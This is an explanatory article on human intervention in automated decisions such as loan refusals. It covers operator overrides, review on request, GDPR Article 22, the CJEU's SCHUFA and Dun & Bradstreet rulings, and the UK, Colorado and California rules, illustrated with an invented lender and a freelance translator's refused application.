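# Human intervention in AI decisions: operator overrides and review on request

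## What human intervention in an automated decision is

Human intervention in an automated decision occurs when a person changes or stops a computer system's decision about someone, or decides the case again. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, public agencies to calculate benefits, and insurers to settle medical claims. Some of the results are wrong, and the people affected can seldom see why. Organisations therefore have procedures for intervening, which range from a button on a clerk's screen to a legal right to have a person review the case.

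An invented lender makes these procedures easier to compare. Its system decides 10,000 loan applications a month and refuses 3,000 of them. If experienced loan officers gave every refused file a full look, they would find 300 of the refusals wrong, or one in ten. Nobody at the lender knows in advance which 300. (Some of the 7,000 approvals are presumably mistakes too, but the example leaves those aside.)

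### Automated and AI-assisted decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes with no meaningful human involvement. UK law defines it in almost the same words. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a March 2026 draft from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the legal definition of automated decision-making (ADM). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

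According to the ICO, the legal safeguards for automated decisions apply only if no person is involved, the system itself makes a decision, and the outcome is significant. To make a decision, the system must evaluate personal information, not just apply a rule that someone fixed beforehand. When a business accepts only certain payment cards, its software just carries out a decision the business has already made. A lettings platform makes a decision when it weighs a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease. An outcome is significant if it changes the person's legal position, as the refusal of a benefit does, or affects them to a similar degree. The ICO counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as significant, but ordinarily not a film recommendation. The lender's refusals qualify if nobody reads the files before the letters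 go out.

A decision is AI-assisted when a person has a real part in it. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning. By contrast, a person has no real part in the decision when a factory's algorithm predicts each worker's productivity and sets the pay for every shift, with nobody reviewing the figure.

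One system can produce both human and automated decisions, depending on how each file is handled. In its work on recruitment, the ICO describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because an automated process gave a low score. Only the successful candidate got a human decision, although the manager handled both applications. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, asks organisations in *Ensuring individuals can fully exercise their rights* (2022) to consider software that sorts CVs and leaves some at the end of a queue too long for any recruiter to reach. Those applicants have in practice had an automated decision, even if the employer did not intend it.

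Classifying a decision as automated can lead to a large fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings in incidents between 2018 and 2022. Drivers lost their income from the platform while they were blocked. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the deactivations counted as automated because no human took any part in the decision-making. Uber has appealed. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that its policies include human reviews. In the text on Euronext, Uber also denies ever automating a permanent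 deactivation. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a human was involved at all.

Some rules cover both kinds of decision, so that question doesn't arise. *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, sets out what an organisation's privacy policy must include if its computer programs "make or inform" decisions that significantly affect people. An Australian lender would still have to include this information if an employee signed off each refusal.

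### Who takes part

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, defines the data subject as the person whose data an organisation processes, here the loan applicant. The controller is the organisation that determines why and how to process the data. The EU's AI Act uses different terms. Its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, make the deployer an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the provider one that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The lender is both controller and deployer, and it is responsible for the refusals. The provider is the software firm that sold the lender the system, or the lender itself if it built its own.

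Two kinds of employee intervene in automated decisions. An operator watches or uses the system at work and may act on its outputs before anyone complains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the operator must have the training to supervise the system and enough authority to override it. (The AI Act uses "operator" differently, to cover companies such as providers, deployers and importers.) A reviewer re-examines a decision already made because the person affected has asked for a review. In a small firm one employee may do both jobs, but an operator checks a stream of outputs, most of them probably fine, while a reviewer examines a single decision that the applicant says is wrong.

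### Three occasions for stepping in

Human intervention starts with an operator's own assessment of a case, a sign that the system is not behaving as expected, or a request from the person affected.

An operator who acts on their own judgement intervenes while the system is running, ideally before the result reaches anyone. The EDPS regards this as the moment when oversight matters most, since the operator can still prevent the harm. The operator reviews only the cases that appear on the screen, one at a time, which is difficult when there are many. Assuming twenty working days in a month, the lender refuses 150 people a day, so one operator reading every refusal in an eight-hour shift would have little more than three minutes for each. Hurried operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

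A deviation from expected behaviour can show up in a single file or across thousands. To identify individual cases that need a person, the CNIL suggests in *Using an AI system in production* (2022) a confidence indicator, which scores how sure the system is of its output. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that should pass a case to an operator when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It warns that a system may calculate that its uncertainty is high and still continue, unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case over. To detect patterns across files, the CNIL asks whether software automatically analyses the system's logs and alerts someone to a failure, an attack or abnormal operation. If the lender's refusal rate jumps from 30 to 45 per cent in a week with no change in who is applying, a manager has good reason to stop the system before opening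 any individual file.

Checking a sample is a slower way to find such faults. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* gives 10 per cent of the logs as an example sampling rate. A random tenth of the lender's decisions for the month would contain about 300 refusals, about 30 of them wrong. The other 270 wrong refusals would stand unless staff found a shared cause among the 30 and used it to trace the rest. As the EDPS notes, sampling also comes late, because the decisions have usually taken effect by the time anyone reads them.

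In review on request, a reviewer examines a single decision after it has been made, because the person affected asked. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) states that an organisation's own spot checks cannot replace this review, because the person affected must be able to start it. The number of cases reviewed therefore depends on how many people ask. If none of the lender's 3,000 refused applicants asked for a review, the lender would correct none of its 300 mistakes this way, however good its reviewers were.

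### Before and after the decision

Regulators use "intervention" in both a wide and a narrow sense, which causes confusion. The EDPS counts an operator overriding, suspending or disregarding an output as intervention. The ICO uses the word only for the review that a data subject can demand after an automated decision, and calls a person's part in making a decision "human involvement".

A decision does not legally count as automated if a person has real involvement in it before the organisation applies it, while they can still change it. A later review can correct the result, but the original decision was still automated. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, makes the same distinction using the terms *ex ante* and *ex post*, and suggests that intervention under the GDPR may be one example of the broader human oversight that the AI Act requires.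 If the lender's operators properly read 200 refusals a month before the letters go out, and have the power to change them, those 200 decisions are AI-assisted, but the remaining 2,800 are still automated.

What a person can do on stepping in varies a good deal:

- Disregard the output, and decide the case as if the system had produced nothing.
- Override it, by putting a different human decision in its place in that one case.
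- Reverse a decision already made, after a review.
- Suspend the system, for all cases or for one class of them, until someone has dealt with the fault.
- Re-decide past cases that the same fault may have spoiled.

The last two are often needed together, because suspending a system protects future applicants but does nothing for the people it has already refused. Suspension also takes more authority than changing a single file. The EDPS recommends a formal "stop-the-line" power, which lets operators halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal.

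The override rate is how often operators change the outputs they see, and the reversal rate is how often reviewers change the decisions they review on request. Neither rate measures accuracy. Among 500 of the lender's refusals picked at random, about 50 would be wrong. If operators reviewed all 500 and correctly changed 25, their override rate would be 5 per cent, but they would have missed about half the errors. A high rate is easier to interpret, at least as a warning. The ICO treats regular reversals as a possible sign of a problem in the system, and the EDPS says that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be used until its owners have fixed it.

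### One refused application

One of the 300 is a freelance translator whose clients pay her in two large sums a year. The system checks her last three months of bank data, finds no income, and refuses the loan.

An operator who opens the file before the letter goes out might notice the two payments further back and override the refusal. The translator would get her loan and never hear of the mistake. She doesn't have to do anything, but the correction depends on her file being one of those the operator reads with some care.

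Or a recent software update may have caused the system to treat irregular income as no income. Refusals of self-employed applicants rise, and an alert prompts a manager to suspend automated decisions for that group. Staff then review every file since the update, including hers, and she receives a second letter that replaces the first. This works only if the fault affects enough people to cause a noticeable rise in refusals. If the system had misread bank data for her alone, there would have been no alert.

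If neither prevents the refusal, she can ask for a review. She can send her tax return, which the system never had, and the ICO expects the reviewer to consider new evidence along with the data behind the original decision. This is the only stage at which she has any say, although she knows her income best. But she must know that she can ask for a review and think it worth the trouble.

### Four views of what intervention is for

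People who write and study these procedures disagree about their purpose, and the lender would spend its money differently under each view. Some hold that people are owed a human review of any decision that seriously affects them, a claim that has a legal basis in Article 22 of the GDPR. On this view, the lender should put its best people on reviews. Others want trained operators who can override or stop the system while it runs, as Article 14 of the AI Act envisages for high-risk systems, so the lender should pay for staff to monitor it. Sceptics doubt that either kind of oversight works well enough to rely on. The EDPS shares some of that doubt. It considers oversight an important safeguard, but says it is no "silver bullet" and cannot replace sound design. On that view, the lender should first repair the system that produces the 300 wrong refusals. Others think organisations should be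 free to automate and that limited review is enough protection. UK law has moved in this direction. The ICO tells organisations that they may make automated decisions "subject to some restrictions", and *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires them to tell people about significant decisions of this kind, hear their side, and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention.

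## The case for a right to human review

Supporters of a right to human review start from the person who is refused, such as the translator with her two payments a year. They argue that the lender owes her a review by a person who will listen to her account and can change the outcome, as well as a good average result across all its applicants.

### Why a person should look again

Part of the case for human review is that a scoring model calculates its result from a fixed list of inputs, so a fact missing from the list can't affect the result, however much it matters. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against the right but retells a case that shows its appeal. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, so she could not get federal housing assistance. The error came out only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

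Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that people can respond to new arguments and information in ways that a mechanical process cannot. The contrast is weaker now that language models can read a tax return and a covering letter, and a lender could build a system that accepts both. But the translator would depend on the lender having thought of cases like hers, and she would have nobody to turn to if the new system misread her letter too.

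Supporters also believe that people are entitled to a hearing, whether or not it is likely to change the result. Bellovin points out in *Contestability* that the US Constitution or a statute often already obliges a government agency to let people challenge its decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a chance to be heard before their benefits stop. People can't answer a case they don't understand, so Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* stresses the need for intelligible notice. These constitutional duties bind governments, not private lenders. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a right modelled on due process for AI decisions more widely, and mention loans among the decisions at stake.

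The third argument is that complaints expose errors nobody inside the organisation would find. Suppose a fault makes the lender's system refuse 20 extra people a month, all of them paid in a foreign currency. The refusal rate rises from 30 to 30.2 per cent, which no manager would notice. One applicant who complains can lead a reviewer to the cause, and staff can then look for the other 19. Lawfare makes the same argument to government agencies and adds that such corrections save money in the long run. But complaints expose only errors that people have a reason to report. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) cites the researcher Reuben Binns's point that people who wrongly receive a benefit have no incentive to challenge the decision. Complaints would therefore not reveal the lender's mistaken approvals.

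### Systems that people can contest

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, wants to protect data subjects but finds two kinds of problem with the current right to human intervention. First, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions made with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Second, even where the right clearly applies, people may lack the information they need to use it, or the person who intervenes may have biases of their own.

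Almada proposes "contestability by design", which treats the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes the bare minimum, which is that users and third parties should be able to "effectively seek human intervention". The lender would have to plan for this before buying or building a system. Its staff would need to be able to see which bank data the system had used, correct an income figure and run the application again. If the software stored only the final refusal, a reviewer could read the translator's tax return but could not compare it with the data the system had used.

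Contesting a decision also takes more than having a person look at it. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, calls the right to contest the apex of the data subject's tools and argues that it cannot be reduced to human intervention. Bayamlıoğlu (2021), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, similarly treats the right to contest as the core remedy. A reviewer who rereads the translator's file and confirms the refusal has intervened, but the translator has hardly contested the refusal unless she could say what was wrong with it and get an answer on that point.

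Kaminski and Urban sort the forms such a right could take into four basic types, using two axes. The first runs from precise rules, such as "reply within 30 days", to open standards, such as "reply within a reasonable time". The second runs from procedure to substance. A scheme may guarantee the translator only a hearing, or it may also specify when she must win, perhaps whenever the lender had her income wrong. Whichever type a legislature picks, Kaminski and Urban want the individual right in addition to regulation of whole systems, which had been the focus of recent US proposals.

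### From the 1978 French law to the GDPR

European law has had some version of the right for almost fifty years. Article 2 of France's 1978 law on data processing and civil liberties barred court and administrative decisions that involved judging someone's conduct from being based on automatic processing that described their profile or personality. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to create a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate the person. According to Huq, neither law had much practical effect. Only one German ruling seems to have touched on the Directive's version, and it held that the right didn't cover credit scoring.

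Lazcoz and de Hert examined the Directive's drafts to find out what had worried the European Commission. In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and warned of powerful institutions judging them solely on their "data shadow". By 1992 it also worried that officials might give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, because it looks objective and incontrovertible, and abdicate their responsibility. Review on request gives people a way to take part, but it does less to stop officials deferring to software, since a reviewer can defer to it too.

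### What Article 22 provides

The GDPR took over from the Directive in May 2018. Its Article 22, which some now propose to amend, has four paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the paragraph is a prohibition in principle, although its wording suggests a right that each person must claim. A lender can therefore break it even if no applicant objects. The case is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency it concerned.

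Paragraph 2 contains the exceptions. A controller may automate a significant decision in any of these situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The data subject has explicitly consented.

These exceptions are so broad that critics have compared the article to Swiss cheese, according to Lazcoz and de Hert. An online lender might argue that it can't offer the contract without automation, or it might add a consent box to the application form, though the GDPR defines consent strictly.

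Article 22(3) of the GDPR contains the right to human review. A controller that relies on contract or consent to make a solely automated decision must give the data subject at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by law, but in SCHUFA the CJEU held that such a law must include the same rights in its safeguards. The article does not set out the steps of a review.

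Paragraph 4 restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Even a controller with a valid exception may make such decisions only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

Oddly, the translator may have fewer rights under Article 22 if a loan officer considered her file than if nobody did. The right to review in paragraph 3 applies only to automated decisions, so she does not have it if the officer has a real part in refusing her. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the controller is then also exempt from its special duties to inform people about automated decisions.

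### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another grants or refuses the loan. SCHUFA supplies German businesses with scores that predict, for example, whether a person will repay. A woman known in the case as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

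The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, and the CJEU said it is. It considered the word "decision" broad enough to cover a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was a form of profiling. The score also affected people significantly, because a bank that received a poor one almost always refused the loan. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it did not have the information.

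A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the exceptions in paragraph 2. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied one, because that law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. According to commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. A bank that often lent to people with poor scores, after weighing other evidence, could argue that the score did not determine its decisions.

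### Dun & Bradstreet: what the company must explain

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, citing trade secrets. In October 2019 the court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing further. The information it had already given her showed that her credit standing was very good, despite the refusal.

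CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what she was entitled to know. The CJEU answered that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges connected this to Article 22(3), reasoning that people can't make full use of their right to comment on a decision or contest it unless they understand the reasons for it.

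A threat to a trade secret may count as a legitimate interest, but it does not in principle exclude access, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Austria's rule that such a threat normally excluded access was unlawful. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. The person affected may never see all of that information.

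A one-sentence explanation might be enough for the translator. If the lender told her that its decision rested on finding no income in her last three months of bank data, she would know what to send. But a short explanation is hard to check. The Vienna court's expert thought CK should get the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same method over a year. It was reasonable to question the agency's account in her case, and she could have used this information to test it.

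### Would a better machine be enough?

Huq, writing about government decisions, would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He concludes that a general right to a human decision is not justified by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand for individual treatment, or the wider effects on society. Human decisions can be worse than machine ones. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

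Huq uses "well-calibrated" to mean, at a minimum, that a tool does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual performance standards. The law would also require due process, privacy and equality. Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgement, or where there is too little data or nothing suitable to predict. He doubts that individuals make reliable monitors and suggests that frequent audits could guard against excessive trust in machines.

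One reply is that a system can be right on average and still wrong about a particular person. Suppose 200 applicants show no income for three months, and the system gives each a 40 per cent chance of defaulting. If 80 of them would default, the system is perfectly calibrated, because the predicted rate matches the real one. The other 120, including the translator, would have repaid. An audit of the predictions would find no fault, but a reviewer who saw her tax return would have good reason to think she was likely to repay. Huq could respond that the lender should collect a full year of bank data from everyone. Perhaps it should, but somebody has to notice the problem first, as the translator already has.

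Huq's alternative also needs people who can invoke it. He wants courts to be able to enforce the right, and it is hard to sue over a badly built system without first finding out how it treated you. This is a good reason to prefer Kaminski and Urban's combination of individual rights and system-wide regulation. Huq's case is stronger against having humans make every decision than against letting people ask for a second look. Even a second look may reduce accuracy, however. Psyche warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. If that were also true of reviewers who receive new evidence, supporters would have to rely mainly on the claim that people are owed a hearing.

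### The enforcement record

Lazcoz and de Hert have a more practical complaint. They call Article 22 "an unenforceable second-class right". When they wrote in 2022, neither it nor the Directive's Article 15 had ever been central to a case before the CJEU, and national rulings were scarce. They also doubt that individuals have the power to contest automated decisions effectively. They would rather treat human intervention as part of the controller's accountability. The lender would have to show that its reviewers and operators make a real difference, using a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's risks that it would keep up to date.

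Calling the right "unenforceable" is now too strong. Lazcoz and de Hert themselves mention that in 2021 the Italian regulator fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it lacked the safeguards in paragraph 3. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings and the Dutch fine against Uber came later, though Uber's appeal is pending.

Still, enforcement has been very slow. OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018, and the CJEU answered the Wiesbaden court's question in December 2023. CK won her case in October 2019 and was still trying to have the ruling enforced in February 2025. Both women were seeking information rather than human review of the refusal. Few applicants would spend five years in court over a €10 phone contract. An impact assessment doesn't depend on anyone's persistence, but it wouldn't give the translator a say in her own case.

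## How a request for review is handled, from notice to reply

The translator's say in her own case depends on the lender doing a series of routine administrative tasks properly. A mistake in any of them can leave her with no more say than she had before.

Suppose she lives in the UK and applies for £8,000. On Monday 1 February 2027 the lender's system refuses her without anyone having read her file. The system used her bank data from 1 November to 31 January. Her clients paid her £19,000 in April and £17,000 on 28 October, four days before that period began.

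### The rules behind the procedure

Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives people the right to be told about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. It doesn't describe how any of this should work. The ICO's guidance does, but it was still a draft in November.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people a right to "meaningful human review" when an automated tool has materially influenced a decision against them on matters such as loans, jobs and housing. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, unlike Article 22C, covers AI-assisted decisions as well as automated ones. It excludes fraud-prevention technologies, so a person blocked by a fraud check may have no right to a review.

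The legislature told Colorado's attorney general to write detailed rules. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed its first proposal on 11 August 2026 and took comments until late October. It circulated a revised draft on 6 October. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November.

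The Colorado Department of Law's August proposal, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, deals with many practical questions that the ICO leaves open. Deployers will have to follow the adopted text, which may differ from the proposal.

### The notice of refusal

The lender could write, "Unfortunately you do not meet our lending criteria." The translator would not know whether the problem was her debts, her address or her income, and she might send the wrong documents or give up.

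The ICO wants controllers to explain the particular decision, and does not accept a repeat of the general privacy notice. A refused borrower might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The translator most needs the period, because it shows her that the lender never looked at October. The lender must also tell her how to challenge the decision, preferably in the same letter. The ICO adds that unclear information can lead people to use their rights unnecessarily, so a vague letter can also create extra work for the lender.

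A Colorado lender would have thirty days, until 3 March, to send its notice. The notice would have to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights. A lender that already sends refusal notices under federal credit law can use one letter for both purposes if the letter includes everything the state requires.

In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed that the reasons must also be specific. A deployer could not simply cite its internal standards, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment master's student Kerry Thornhill filed on the October draft, explains why naming a type of data isn't enough. A job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer says it recorded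 four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

By that standard, "your income" would be a poor explanation for the translator, yet the department's own sample letter to a scholarship applicant lists it among the reasons. If a refusal resulted from incomplete information, the August proposal would have required the deployer to say so and list what else it needed. But the lender's system registered nothing as missing. It found three full months of bank data and an income of zero, so the lender would have had no reason to ask for more.

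### Making the request

The translator writes to the lender on 8 February. She explains that her clients pay her in April and October, and attaches her tax return and two invoices.

A refused applicant is unlikely to cite Article 22C when she complains. If the refusal letter gave only a general complaints address, an agent might log her as an unhappy customer and send a standard apology. The ICO recognises that people who challenge a decision may be making representations, asking for human intervention and contesting the result at the same time. Staff therefore need to treat a complaint about a refusal as a request for review, even if it is plainly worded.

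The Colorado Department of Law proposed requirements for how people request a review. A deployer would have to offer at least two ways to ask, including an online one if it has a website, and have someone capable of handling requests monitor those channels. People could ask at any hour, without opening a new account or paying to prove their identity. The deployer would also have to let them explain why they want a review, identify the information they dispute and supply evidence.

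A web form can meet most of those conditions and still fail if it has a drop-down menu of reasons and no way to attach a file. The translator might have to choose "incorrect data", although her bank data are correct, and the reviewer would never see her tax return.

In the UK, the lender must act without undue delay and within one month of receiving the request, so by 8 March. The month runs from the day the request arrives, even if the complaints desk takes a fortnight to pass it on. The lender can take two more months if the request is complex or she has made several, but it must tell her so by 8 March and explain why. Under Colorado's August proposal, the lender would have to acknowledge the request within 10 days, by 18 February, and complete the review and reply within 45 days, by 25 March.

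### Correcting the data

The translator also asks for the data the lender used. The list arrives on 15 February and includes a missed card payment from 2025, but she is sure she made that payment.

The Colorado Act lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. In August, the Colorado Department of Law added a rule that a person's own statement would be enough to establish a mistake if the deployer had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents to support it. The person could then ask for reconsideration, in which the deployer repeats the decision-making process with the corrected data.

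Correcting the card payment presumably wouldn't get the translator her loan, because the system would still find no income in three months. Her bank data were accurate, but the system drew the wrong inference from them. Contestability draws the same distinction between correcting data and questioning an inference. A lender that handled every challenge as a data correction would fix the card payment, rerun the application and close the case.

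Businesses object to how much information Colorado would make them disclose. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a company's model. That risk seems real if many applicants pool their results. But the Chamber wants deployers to disclose only the categories of personal data behind a score, and a category such as "credit history" would not have shown the translator that her file wrongly listed a missed payment.

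The Chamber has a stronger argument about data that the deployer doesn't hold. Under the October draft, a deployer would have fifteen days to list every third party that has the relevant data and give instructions for exercising rights against each. A lender that buys data through several intermediaries might not meet that deadline, and the Chamber asks for 45 days.

Applicants can get an answer sooner by requesting correction and review together. The August proposal allowed 45 days for each, so the translator might not get an answer until 9 May if she waited for the correction before requesting a review.

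### Choosing the reviewer

On 16 February the lender assigns the case to a loan officer. Under the Colorado Act, a human review is meaningful only if the reviewer meets all of these conditions:

- He has authority to approve, modify or override the decision.
- He considers the relevant primary evidence available.
- He has training in how to conduct the review.
- He does not default to the system's output.
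- He has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its main limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

The ICO has a similar list. Without authority, the officer could only send a recommendation to the credit department, which might ignore it. Without knowledge of the system, he might mistake "income: £0" for a verified fact, when it only means that the software recognised no income in three months.

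The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision and who considers primary evidence, among other requirements. Crenshaw mentions only the training and authority, leaving out half the definition, when complaining that the October draft was more prescriptive than the statute. The department did go beyond the statute on independence. In August it proposed that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate.

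This rule matters most when a loan officer has signed the refusal. Nobody signed the translator's refusal, so any pressure on her reviewer would more likely come from a manager with a target for reducing defaults. The August proposal also addresses that risk. It would bar upper management from steering reviewers and require the deployer to protect them from retaliation. The ICO expects reviewers to have discretion and authority, but its draft does not separately require them to be independent.

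### Looking at the case afresh

The officer opens the file on 24 February. The ICO expects him to do more than check that the system worked, and wants him to have access to all the original facts as well as the applicant's new evidence. If he checked only the system, he would confirm the refusal, because the bank data loaded correctly, the software found no income, and the lender refuses applicants without income.

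The Colorado Department of Law was less consistent in August. In one of its examples, a shop refuses a customer a store card at the till. The reviewer finds that the tool worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence. In another, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease, partly because of recorded breaches of the rental agreement. The tenant shows that he was not at fault for some of them. The reviewer has to consider this new evidence because the tool never had it.

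The translator's case resembles the tenant's only because she sent her tax return. If she had just written "please look again", an officer following the store-card example could have confirmed the refusal in a few minutes. How thoroughly a deployer reviews a case would then depend on how well the applicant understood the refusal, which is another reason to want a precise notice.

The August proposal also barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review, presumably so that the reviewer would not rely on a second model to confirm the first model's result. The Act's definition of the technology excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review. The officer could therefore use software to summarise the tax return, but not to score the translator's income.

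Such a ban prevents reviewers from rerunning the application with the right income, which would be a quick way to find out whether income was the only problem. The department seems to have allowed a rerun only after someone had corrected the data or the system. UK reviewers face no such ban, although the ICO would expect them to use their own discretion whatever the second result.

The officer can decide this case without the system. He reads a full year of statements and matches the two payments to the invoices and the tax return. He concludes that the translator earns £36,000 a year and can afford the repayments, so he reverses the refusal.

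### When a review costs too much

Colorado deployers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a condition that Article 22C does not contain. The Colorado Department of Law proposed in August that deployers weigh seven factors:

- the type of review required
- how much harm the decision does
- whether it is reversible
- how much the reviewer would gain from examining primary evidence
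- the deployer's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review
- whether qualified reviewers are available

The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not reasonable.

If 150 of the lender's 3,000 refused applicants ask for a review each month, and each review takes an hour, the reviews will take 150 hours, roughly the work of one full-time officer at a company that handles 10,000 applications. The lender would struggle to argue that this is unreasonable. A credit union with three employees might succeed with that argument, at least for small loans. The question will come up because the Colorado Act has no exemption for small organisations.

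When a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the department would presume that a review is reasonable. The department's examples concern housing, and an ordinary personal loan probably wouldn't qualify. A deployer could rebut the presumption by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. But the deployer can hardly know whether a review would change the outcome until someone has done it.

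### The reply and the repair

The lender replies by letter on 1 March, a week before the UK deadline. It explains that the officer counted the April and October payments as income and has approved the loan.

Reasons matter more when the refusal stands. If the lender wrote only that it had reviewed the decision and would not change it, the translator could not tell whether anyone had opened her tax return. She would learn much more if the lender wrote that it accepted she earned £36,000, but that her existing debts made the repayments unaffordable. The Colorado Department of Law's August proposal would have required deployers to state the result, the type of review, the factors the reviewer considered and the reasons. Deployers would have had to relate those reasons to the evidence in the case, not just recite the system's general logic. The ICO's draft doesn't prescribe the contents of a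 reply, although the lender should keep a record of how the officer reviewed the decision.

The £8,000 loan arrives on 5 March. By then the translator has paid a £3,000 bill with a credit card at 24 per cent interest instead of from the loan at 9 per cent. Over the 28 days since 5 February, the difference comes to about £35, which reversing the decision does not return. A lender serious about repairing the harm would refund the £35, correct the card payment in its own records and look for other applicants whose income fell outside the three-month window.

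Pausing a decision during the review can prevent some harm, and the August proposal required a pause where possible. A pause would help a tenant keep her home or a claimant keep his benefit while the reviewer worked. It wouldn't help the translator, who would still be without a loan while the refusal was paused.

### California's appeal to a human

California's regulations on automated decision-making also take effect on 1 January 2027. A business that uses the technology for a significant decision must either let people opt out or let them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Section 7221(b) of the regulations contains the appeal option and exempts some hiring and admissions tools from both requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider the information the person appealing sends in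 support.

A business could find it cheaper to offer an appeal than an opt-out. All 10,000 of the invented lender's monthly applicants might opt out, and staff would have to decide those cases from the start, whereas only the 3,000 it refuses have much reason to appeal. The business chooses whether applicants can avoid the system or challenge its decision afterwards.

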